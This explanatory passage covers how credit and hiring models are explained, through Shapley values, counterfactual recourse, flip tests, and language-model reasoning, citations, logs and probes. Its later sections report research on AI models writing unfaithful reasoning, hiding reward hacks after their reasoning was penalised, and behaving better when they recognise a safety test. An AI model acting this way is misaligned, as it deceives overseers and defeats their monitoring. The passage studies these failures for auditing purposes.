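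Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. For sufficiently flexible types of model, including neural networks, using these methods to infer how the model behaves near a case can be no better than random guessing. The same applies to some related tasks, such as finding out whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore, or what an applicant should change to get a different decision.

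The theorem describes what can happen across all models of a flexible type, so SHAP may still work on a particular one. Real credit models probably respond to debt more consistently than the second debt model above, partly because some developers require risk to rise steadily with debt. In FinRegLab's perturbation test, good SHAP tools clearly beat random features. But the theorem means that a lender cannot rely on SHAP's mathematical properties and needs this kind of test evidence for its own model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the reader needs to know and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. A credit officer who wants to know whether the debt decided the outcome can enter a lower debt and see how the score changes.

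Later work has extended the negative results. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation narrows down the models that could have produced it. Explanations from several popular methods, including SHAP, narrow them down very little unless the reader already knows that the model belongs to a restricted class. This strengthens the case for giving validators the model itself, or at least a description of its structure, along with the attributions.

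Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability*, built small classifiers in which a feature irrelevant to a prediction received a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. To fix this, *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) kept Shapley's formula but changed the quantity it divides among the features, which avoided all the known examples of the problem.

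A simpler change of the same sort can help the lender, which is to explain the decision instead of the score. If refusal counts as 1 and acceptance as 0, and the baseline is a clean record, debt and missed payments each get ½ and account age gets 0. A letter based on these values would never cite the new account. The baseline still matters, because missed payments would again get 0 if the baseline were someone who was just approved with the same payment record.

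Another fix is to report interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and Back*, showed that an extended form of Shapley values can recover a model's full structure if its interactions involve only a limited number of features at a time. Against a clean record, the credit applicant would get 8 points for missed payments, 4 for debt, 2 for account age and 4 for the interaction between debt and missed payments. These values distinguish the original model from the one without an interaction, and they show that paying off the debt would remove 8 points. The approach is practical for three features, but a model with 652 has 212,226 possible pairs, so an engineer would have to choose which to show a reviewer.

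## Explaining one decision by what would have changed it: counterfactuals

Three things count against the applicant who scores 26: high debt, missed payments and a recently opened account. The table shows the result of removing each one while keeping everything else the same.

| Change | New score | Decision | Open to the applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 18 | accept | Yes, by paying it off |
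| No missed payments | 14 | accept | No, unless the record is wrong |
| Older account | 24 | refuse | Only by waiting, and it would not be enough |

The first two rows are counterfactual explanations, the form that the Court of Justice said could be sufficient for CK. Missed payments have the largest attribution when measured against a clean record, but they are in the past, whereas the applicant can still act on debt.

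The rankings differ because one method identifies what raised the score and the other identifies what would have reversed the decision. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare the reasons in a US refusal letter to a justification, and counterfactuals to practical guidance for next time. They warn that guidance alone can mislead, because a search for the easiest change may leave out a trait that counted heavily but that the applicant cannot change. An applicant told only to "pay off your debt" has useful advice but might never learn about the missed payments, and so would not dispute them if the record was false.

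### Searching for the nearest change

With eight kinds of applicant, anyone can find the counterfactuals by reading the table of scores. For a larger model, software has to search for them:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) = accept and x′ ∈ A

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is a changed version of it, d measures the distance between the two, and A is the set of versions the engineer allows.

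Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of search as a way to explain decisions without disclosing how a model works. For neural networks they replaced the condition on the decision with a penalty:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the score f(x′) is far from the target y′. The second grows as x′ moves away from the applicant. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. It also runs the search from several random starting points, because a single search can get stuck. The different runs can produce several counterfactuals.

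Wachter and colleagues' test on law student data shows how much the counterfactual depends on the distance measure d. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes, as measured by d, that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With race restricted to valid values and a plain squared distance, the counterfactual was a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so the plain distance understated how large a change in them was. Wachter and colleagues then used a sum of absolute changes, dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread. The counterfactual became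 an exam score of 34.9, with the grade average unchanged at 2.7.

### What the search should be allowed to change

A counterfactual that gives a student a grade average of 8.4 is implausible, because no such student could exist. Engineers can prevent such counterfactuals by limiting each feature to the range seen in the data, or by accepting only counterfactuals that resemble many real cases.

A plausible change can still be impossible for a particular person. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on. Their software takes a list of permitted changes, which might allow a person to gain a doctorate but not to lose one or become younger. For a linear model, it either finds the easiest permitted change that would lead to approval or proves that none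 exists.

A validator can run this search on every refused applicant and count the people who have no recourse. The count depends on the lender's limit as well as the features. If the lender lowered its limit from 20 to 16, it would refuse everyone with two missed payments, including people with low debt and an older account. They could do nothing to get approved until the missed payments dropped off their records.

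Advice also has to take account of cause and effect, because changing one feature often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The ordinary search would return a 33% raise, to $100,000, or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a salary of $85,000 also brings $3,000 of extra savings, so a 14% raise would be enough.

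The error can also go the other way. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who needs a higher income and gets it by changing jobs. That resets the applicant's length of employment, which the model also uses, so the lender refuses again.

Few lenders know these causal relationships precisely. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations linking the features, and proposes methods that aim for a high probability of success instead.

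Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, partly because counterfactuals can be used to find errors in the data. This reasoning is sound for finding errors, because a clerk's error in the payment record does not change the debt, so a reviewer can reasonably vary one feature at a time. The reviewer should also ignore the limits on what the applicant can change, since those limits would exclude missed payments from the search. The lender therefore needs one search for advising applicants and a less restricted one for checking records.

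### Accurate reasons that offer no way to approval

When a lender uses SHAP to choose the reasons for a refusal, applicants may read those reasons as advice. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) used three public credit datasets to test how well following that advice would work. They listed up to four reasons for each refused applicant and checked every possible change to each named feature.

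A logistic regression refused 56.1% of applicants in FICO's home-equity credit data. Of those refused, 41.0% could have won approval by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two together, and 22.2% had no recourse. For 77.3% of the refused applicants, SHAP identified no feature that would have won approval if changed on its own.

Much of that failure comes from the model, because 59% of refused applicants had no such feature. SHAP listed at least one for slightly more than half of the applicants who had any. Removing unchangeable features from the list helped only a little. The recourse figures are also optimistic, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone.

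Naming the right feature may not be enough either. On another dataset, a tree-based model refused an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved the same applicant at 66%, but not at 55%. Someone who followed advice to use less credit could reduce their use too far and still be refused.

Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who have no recourse and notifying developers or regulators. A US lender could not withhold the reasons, because Regulation B requires them whether or not they help the applicant. It could send the accurate reasons and add that nothing the applicant can change would currently lead to approval. Notifying developers is a good idea, because a high share of such people may be a fault in the model.

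### Choosing among several answers

The refused applicant has six counterfactuals, one for each kind of applicant that the lender accepts. Two of them, low debt and no missed payments, need only a single change. If every change counts as 1, these two are equally near, so distance alone can't determine which one the software should give. Real models have far more possibilities. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that some types of counterfactual may not exist for a given decision, while others always exist but there can be very many of them.

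A more elaborate distance measure breaks the tie, but for a questionable reason. Most applicants have none of the three features, so the median absolute deviation of each is zero and Wachter and colleagues' formula would divide by zero. A common substitute is the standard deviation. If 30% of applicants have high debt and 20% have missed payments, the standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.40, so changing the debt is a distance of 1/0.46 = 2.2 and changing the missed payments is a distance of 1/0.40 = 2.5. The distance for debt is smaller only because more applicants have high debt. If the two percentages were reversed, the software would recommend changing the missed payments, even though neither change would be any easier for the applicant.

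Barocas and colleagues object to any scaling based on data for the same reason. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes are to make, which also differs from person to person.

The lender therefore has to decide which changes count as small, and it can do so in its own interest. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could explain how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns it the most, without mentioning a different change that would get the applicant a cheaper loan. Offering several counterfactuals gives the applicant more choice, but with enough of them a competitor could reconstruct the model. An auditor should ask for the distance measure and the list of permitted changes, because the explanations depend on both.

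### Advice that expires

Suppose the applicant spends a year paying off the debt, and the lender retrains its model in the meantime. Defaults have risen, so the constant in the formula goes from 8 to 11. The applicant now scores 21 instead of 18, and the lender refuses again.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) were the first to measure how often this happens, in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They trained models on older data, generated advice, retrained on newer or corrected data, and counted how much of the advice no longer worked. The failure rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and dataset. When they used Wachter and colleagues' method and retrained on a corrected German credit dataset, the rate was 4% for a logistic regression, 24% for one tree-based model and 37% for another. On bail data from 1978 and 1980, 98% of the advice from a logistic regression failed even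 though the new model was slightly more accurate than the old one, so high accuracy does not guarantee that advice will last.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran a more systematic test with neural networks. They changed each network in eight ways, such as retraining it on a resampled dataset, adding data or using a different architecture. On average across the eight changes, Wachter and colleagues' method failed 48% of the time on the FICO data and 32–41% of the time on three non-credit datasets.

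These rates are striking because the updates changed few decisions overall. Retraining on resampled data altered about 5% of predictions. But the search for the nearest change stops just inside the approval region, where a small shift in the model is most likely to reverse the decision. Rawal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice that requires smaller changes is more likely to fail.

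Engineers can choose a counterfactual further inside the region. In the credit example, an applicant who pays off the debt and also waits for the account to age would score 16 today and 19 after the update, and would be approved both times. The ordinary search would leave out the waiting because it doesn't change today's decision. The table shows how some methods designed to find counterfactuals that survive updates performed on the FICO data. The last column gives the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread.

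| Method | Advice that survived | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strictest setting | 100.0% | 1.367 |

The most reliable methods required changes at least twice as large. APΔS seems to avoid this trade-off, but it assumes that the network's parameters will change only slightly. On breast cancer data, only 11% of its advice remained valid when the researchers retrained the network from a new random starting point. Lenders should test a method against the kinds of model update they actually make. Another approach, *ElliCE* (2026), looks for advice that holds across a set of models nearly as accurate as the current one.

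Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of an employer whose model favours programmers with frequent activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the employer tells rejected candidates to increase their activity, many may use tools that fake it. The activity then stops predicting skill, and the next version of the model stops using it. In a simulation built from real college grades, refitting the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice by nearly 80%. The researchers had made superficial changes easier than real improvement, so this figure shows how severe the problem can be, not how common it is. The acceptance rate did not fall for people who followed advice limited to the causes of good performance.

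Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could freeze the model for each person who receives advice, or promise to honour the advice for a set period. The lender would then have to accept an applicant whose estimated risk is now 21%. That has a cost, but the lender decides when to update the model and can estimate the effect in advance, while the applicant can do neither. If the lender makes no such promise, it should at least warn applicants in the letter that the model may change.

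### What counterfactuals offer a case reviewer

A credit officer can use counterfactuals to decide which records to check. For the applicant who scores 26, an error in either the debt or the payment record would reverse the decision, but an error in the account's age would not. The officer can therefore check only the debt and payment records.

The same search works on approvals. An applicant with high debt and no other mark scores 12, below the limit of 20, but the true score would be 24 if the lender's data feed had failed to record two missed payments. An applicant who scores 10 because of a young account would need two such errors before the decision changed.

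These cases also show that a decision can be close in two ways. An officer who suspects that the model's weights are slightly wrong needs to know how many points separate the score from the limit, while an officer who suspects the data needs to know how many records would have to change to reverse the decision. A screen that shows only the score leaves out the number of records.

### Flip tests and what they miss

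An auditor can also choose the feature first and run a flip test, which changes one attribute, such as race or sex, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the decision changes. The test also works for other attributes that should be irrelevant. In the original credit model, switching the account age never changes a decision. After the update it can, because an applicant with missed payments and low debt scores 19 with an older account and 21 with a young one. The auditor therefore has to repeat the test after every update.

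Ordinary counterfactuals can fail to reveal that a model depends on an attribute, because the search looks for the nearest change and a change to something else may be nearer. In Wachter and colleagues' law school test, the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students, produced from the same network, left race unchanged.

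A flip test has a more serious weakness if other features the model uses can predict the attribute. Suppose again that everyone under 25 has a young account and nobody else does. The updated model does not use age, so switching an applicant's age never changes the decision, and the model passes. Yet among applicants with missed payments and low debt, the lender now refuses everyone under 25 and accepts everyone older. The test does not detect this because it compares each young applicant with a nonexistent older person who has a young account.

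*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) found that removing race and gender from the data did not reduce discrimination on standard measures.

Better tests let the related features change too. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matches people in one group with similar people in the other, then lists those who received a different decision from their match. It also ranks the features most associated with these differences. At the lender, it would match applicants under 25 with older applicants who have similar debt and payment records, and account age would rank first.

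*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) uses a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. If the changes that lead to approval also make the second model classify applicants as members of the favoured group, the decision model probably relies on a stand-in for the attribute. For a 22-year-old who scores 21, the only change that would lead to approval, apart from removing the missed payments, is an older account, and the second model would then classify the applicant as over 25.

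Neither test can show whether using account age is justified. The auditor would have to check that against repayment data. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought large-scale statistical analysis was likely to be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias.

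## Explaining language models and agents

The credit model reads three yes-or-no features and produces one number. A language model that ranks job applicants reads whole documents and writes text, so its engineers have no columns of data to attribute a score to. They can instead give reviewers the model's written reasons, the passages it cites, a record of its actions or measurements of its internal activity.

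Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 488 guiding questions for providers of such systems. They wrote the questions with a bank's developers and compliance staff but have not yet tested them in a real deployment.

One example system extracts the text of CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and ranks the applicants. A single language model can do several of these steps. A recruiter makes the final decision.

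Suppose an employer is hiring a programmer. A vendor's system, built on another company's language model, gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter the top ten. One applicant scores 58 and comes fourteenth. The model's written reason is limited experience with the programming language Python, but the CV also shows a two-year career break. The recruiter needs to know whether the break lowered the score.

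### Why methods for tables carry over poorly

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each token counts as a feature, computing exact Shapley values for a CV of 800 tokens involves 2⁸⁰⁰ sets of features, a number with 241 digits. Engineers can sample the sets, as Kernel SHAP does, or treat each part of the CV as one feature. Eight parts give only 256 sets, but the recruiter would not be able to tell from a large value for "employment history" whether the career break or the job titles mattered.

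It is also unclear how to remove a word. Deleting "not" from "has not managed a team" reverses the meaning, and deleting several words at random leaves text unlike anything an applicant would send. The model's scores for such text may be a poor guide to how it treats real CVs. Shuffling correlated features causes the same problem.

A model's output can also depend on combinations of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that has to match a name in a claim with the same name in the evidence. Scores for single words cannot show this match. At the employer, the word "Python" might add 20 points only if it appears in both the job description and the CV. Shapley values would give 10 points to each occurrence, although neither adds anything alone. Some methods score pairs of words instead, but pairing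 each token in a 400-token job description with each token in an 800-token CV gives 320,000 pairs.

A ranking also depends on the other applicants. An applicant could fall from tenth to eleventh, and off the recruiter's screen, because someone stronger applied an hour later. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask whether the provider offers tools for interpreting both the match score and the relative ranking.

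Limited access to models is a further obstacle. Integrated gradients requires computing gradients inside the model, which a vendor cannot do if it rents a closed model over the internet. Supervisors give banks little help with this, since SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

Engineers can still test a model by changing the input and running it again, even if the model is closed. The evidence that Punzi and colleagues suggest includes ablation tests, which remove a piece of information from the CV and measure the change in score. The engineer has to repeat each run because many language models generate text partly at random and can score the same CV differently each time.

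Suppose the applicant's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The engineer runs three versions of the CV 20 times each. The original averages 58, a version without the career break averages 66, and a version with more Python experience averages 59. The standard error of a difference between two averages is about 1.3 points. The 8-point effect of the break is therefore real, but the 1-point effect of Python could be chance, so the written reason was probably unfaithful.

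The weakness of flip tests also applies here. Removing the name from a CV still leaves details such as a women's football team or a religious college, so the engineer has to look for everything that could reveal the attribute.

### Stated reasoning

Stated reasoning is the text a language model writes as its reasons, before or after its answer. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought. Stated reasoning is easy to produce, and people can read it without technical training.

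A model's written explanation can expose some errors directly. If the model writes that a job applicant has never used Python, but the CV lists four years of it, a recruiter can correct the mistake without knowing anything about the model's internals.

It is much harder to tell whether the text gives the model's real reasons. Sun distinguishes this faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. Language models learn from human writing, so their reasons usually sound like a person's, whether or not they match the model's computation. A recruiter would have little cause to question "limited experience with Python", for example, because it is a normal reason to reject a programmer.

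One simple check is whether the reasons come before or after the score of 58. A language model produces one token at a time, so reasons written after the score cannot have influenced it. A vendor should therefore have the model write its reasons first, though this does not guarantee that the score depends on them.

One guiding question from Punzi and colleagues is whether the information meant to make the system interpretable accurately reflects the process that generated the output, and how the provider verifies this. Researchers have developed several tests that a provider could use for this.

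### Testing reasons with planted hints

The most common test plants a hint in the question:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model switches to D, the hint almost certainly influenced it.
4. The researcher checks whether the stated reasoning mentions this influence.

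Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one variant, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Models often wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers that such cues favoured, and accuracy on 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran the test on models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. When the professor's supposed opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. Despite this large improvement, a recruiter relying on the stated reasons would still miss the influence in about two cases out of five.

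Later work suggests that whether models disclose using a hint depends heavily on how hard the hint is to use. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families, replicating a study by Emmons and colleagues. Models followed simple hints without disclosing it far more often than a baseline rate would predict. When using the hint required a calculation, they did so at close to the baseline rate. A likely explanation is that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down but needs to work through a harder one in writing.

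This is discouraging for recruitment, because many of the influences that worry employers are simple. A model can react to a name, a university or a career break without writing out any steps. It is more likely to need written steps to add up years of experience across six overlapping jobs, so its stated reasoning should be a better guide for that task.

A vendor can run the hint test on its own system by adding a line such as "referred by a director" to a sample of CVs. It should report both how often the line changes the outcome and how often the model mentions it. Suppose the line changes 5% of one model's decisions and the model doesn't mention it in 80% of those, so the hidden influence affects 4% of applicants. If the line changes 40% of another model's decisions and that model doesn't mention it in 20% of those, the hidden influence affects 8%. The second model looks more faithful,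 but it treats twice as many applicants unfairly with no trace in the record.

### Tests without hints

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary questions. The researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of such after-the-fact justification was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning mode on.

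The low rate for the last model is encouraging, but it counts only faults that produce a contradiction. A model that consistently marked applicants down for career breaks, and consistently cited Python skills as the reason, would pass. The test is still worth running because validators don't need to know the correct answers. A validator could ask whether applicant A suits the job better than applicant B, reverse the order, and look for cases where the model prefers whoever is listed first.

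Other experiments change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after such a change, it may not have depended on the written reasoning. In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which tested 13 models, inserting arithmetic errors into the reasoning lowered accuracy by 50–60% in small models and by much less in larger ones. Adding unnecessary steps lowered accuracy by no more than 6%, even in the smallest models.

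The small models' answers clearly depended on the written arithmetic. The result for the larger models is harder to interpret, because they may have noticed and corrected the error or reached the answer without using the text. The experiment measured robustness, so it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Reasons can also be true but incomplete. *Lie to Me* cites research showing that models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because they omit key factors. If Python experience and the career break both lowered the applicant's score, a reason that mentions only Python is accurate but leaves out the career break, which the recruiter most needs to know about.

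### Google's penalised training run

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods. They also warned that the usefulness of this monitoring may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. An accident at Google shows one way training can make such monitoring less useful.

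*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high grade without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of hacking, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

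If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, the figures imply the following for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. The model seems to have used far fewer hacking-related words even when it mentioned a hack. Counting those words would have shown a 61% improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

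In a similar Google run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that penalising the reasoning text caused the decline, though one small run is not enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A recruitment vendor could repeat the mistake with good intentions. If recruiters complained that the model cited career breaks, the vendor might train it to stop mentioning them. The complaints would stop, but the breaks might still lower the scores. The vendor should instead test how a break affects the score by running the same CVs with and without one.

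### Cited evidence

A model can also point to the text that supports each claim. For the applicant who scored 58, it might cite the line "Python (basic)" in the CV and the requirement for "three years of Python" in the job description. This saves the recruiter from searching both documents and lets them check the claim without trusting the model.

The simplest failure is a citation that does not support the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations in answers written by four generative search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

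Specialised tools can have the same problem. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support them, between 17% and 33% of the time. These figures describe systems from 2023 and 2024, so a vendor needs to measure its current model on its own documents. Software can check whether a quoted line appears in the CV, but a person or another model has to judge whether the line supports the claim.

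Even a correct citation may have had no influence on the answer. A model could reach its conclusion from the career break and then find a line about Python to justify it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) tested for this kind of justification and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. An engineer can test a citation by removing the cited line and rerunning the model. If the score stays at 58, the line did not determine it.

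Accurate citations can also omit relevant evidence. If the CV says "Python (basic)" but describes a large Python project on its last page, a recruiter who sees only the quotation will miss the project. The recruiter therefore needs the whole document, with the cited passages marked.

Cited evidence helps reviewers check whether a claim is true more than it helps them learn why the model made it. Checking the claims may be enough for a recruiter deciding whether to overrule a ranking. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know why the model made its claims, and correct citations could make a discriminatory ranking look well founded. It takes experiments to find out whether seeing the evidence improves people's decisions.

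### Records of actions and tool calls

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it carry out a task over several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. Its explanation can then include a record of what it did. Suppose the recruitment system looks for each applicant's public code before scoring:

| Step | Action | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extract text from the CV | Four years of Python misread as one, because of a two-column layout |
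| 2 | Search a code-sharing site for the applicant's name | Profile of another person with the same name |
| 3 | Request a score from the language model | 58, with the reason "limited experience with Python" |
| 4 | Rank applicants and display the top ten | Fourteenth place, not displayed |

The written reason does not show that anything went wrong. A recruiter who compared the record with the CV could find both mistakes, and a validator could check how often two-column CVs cause the first one. Punzi and colleagues note that extracting information from CVs remains difficult because their layouts vary so much.

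The record of an agent's work has to come from the software around the model, which logs each call as it happens. The agent's own summary is stated reasoning, and it can omit a step or describe one that never happened.

What anyone can reconstruct depends on how much the system logs. Punzi and colleagues ask whether it logs only metadata, such as the time and model version, or the full content. In the example, metadata would show that a search took place but not that it returned the wrong person. They also ask whether the log identifies calls to outside models, with each model's version and output, so that an investigator can establish what each component contributed. However, full logs contain a lot of personal information, which the employer has to protect.

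Applicants who fall just below the cut-off need special attention because the recruiter never sees them. One of the guiding questions suggests logging borderline cases, such as a candidate ranked just below the limit. Another suggests that the interface should make users aware of information it hides by default, including candidates removed from the list.

An accurate record shows that the wrong profile was available to the model, but not whether the profile affected the score of 58. The engineer can find out by replaying step 3 without the profile, provided the log contains the exact prompt and settings and the vendor can still run the same model version. The record also covers only actions the software can observe. If the outside model uses its own search tool, the vendor may receive the answer without any trace of the search.

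### Measurements of internal activity

With access to the model itself, researchers can look for the career break in its internal activity. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer until it produces an output. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to recognise a concept from these numbers. A common form is

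p = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a direction learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. If p is high for CVs with career breaks and low for others, the model's activations contain that information.

They would contain it even if the model made no use of it. To test for use, a researcher edits the activations along the direction and runs the model again:

h′ = h − (v · h − c)v

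Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, and c is a neutral value, such as the midpoint between CVs with and without breaks. If the score rises from 58 to 66 after the edit, the model was probably using the information, something the probe alone could not have shown.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this approach to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they gave commercial and open models realistic details, such as a company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. They could infer candidates' race or gender from clues such as the college attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

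In the open models, the researchers found directions associated with race and gender and neutralised them. This reduced the differences to below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all, while largely preserving the models' performance. The case shows why an auditor should not clear a recruitment system on the basis of its stated reasons. The researchers also relied on ordinary comparisons of outcomes to discover the bias.

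Some developers now report similar work in their system cards. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model often recognised safety tests as tests, so its good behaviour might have depended on that recognition. Researchers identified internal directions related to this awareness, suppressed them and repeated the tests. Harmful behaviour became more common in some of the tests.

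The measurement therefore led to the conclusion that some of the model's good results came from recognising that it was being tested. A validator reading such a finding should ask whether suppressing unrelated directions has the same effect, since any interference can disturb a model. The validator should also treat the original test scores as optimistic, which the model's answers alone would not have justified.

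Other findings show only a correlation. The newsletter writer akulakov describes measurements of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which an internal signal labelled "desperation" rose before the model hacked a reward and dropped after it succeeded. akulakov compares this to emotional coping, but the timing alone does not establish that. The signal might instead track repeated failure, which would also end when the hack worked. Raising or lowering the signal and counting the hacks would show whether it influences hacking. Even without that test, the signal might be useful as a warning that the model is about to hack a reward.

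Internal measurements have a general weakness, which is that their labels may be inaccurate. Researchers name a direction "desperation" or "career break" based on the examples that activate it, but it may also respond to something else. When a model reads a CV, a direction labelled "career break" could partly represent parenthood or illness. Researchers have therefore also tried these methods in auditing exercises, where they can compare the findings with a known fault.

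### What a buyer can obtain

The recruitment vendor may be unable to produce much of this evidence. Punzi and colleagues' table of examples lists some kinds of evidence only for open models, including feature attribution on the model's internal representations and regression tests after the model changes. With a closed model, the vendor depends on what the developer supplies.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them, such as the vendor of a recruitment system, only the high-level information listed in Annex XII. The more detailed documentation in Annex XI, such as the reasons for key design choices, goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The vendor is still responsible for showing that the recruitment system complies.

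Under Article 25(4), the two companies are to set out the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not published any. A vendor with enough bargaining power could ask for fixed model versions, notice of updates and access to the reasoning text. A smaller vendor might do better with an open model that it can examine itself, even if the model performs slightly worse.

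### Language models that explain other models

Engineers also use language models to write explanations of simpler models, as one practitioner in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* did with Shapley values. Both the attributions and the prose can then contain errors.

For the credit applicant who scores 26, the attributions against a clean record are 10 for missed payments, 6 for debt and 2 for account age. A language model might turn them into this paragraph:

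> Your two missed payments raised your score the most. They suggest you have trouble managing money. Your debt also raised it, and your new account had a small effect. Paying off the debt would get you approved.

The attributions support three of the paragraph's five claims. The other two, the remark about managing money and the advice, are invented, so the rate of invented content is 40%. The advice happens to be right for this model, but it does not follow from the attributions, as the model without an interaction showed. The paragraph also omits the baseline.

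Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How Good Is My Story?*, automated part of this check. A second language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the paragraph, and software compares them with the original attributions. This would catch a paragraph that ranked debt first or described it as an advantage. If the software compared only those three items, it would miss the remark about managing money, so someone also has to count the claims that match nothing in the attributions.

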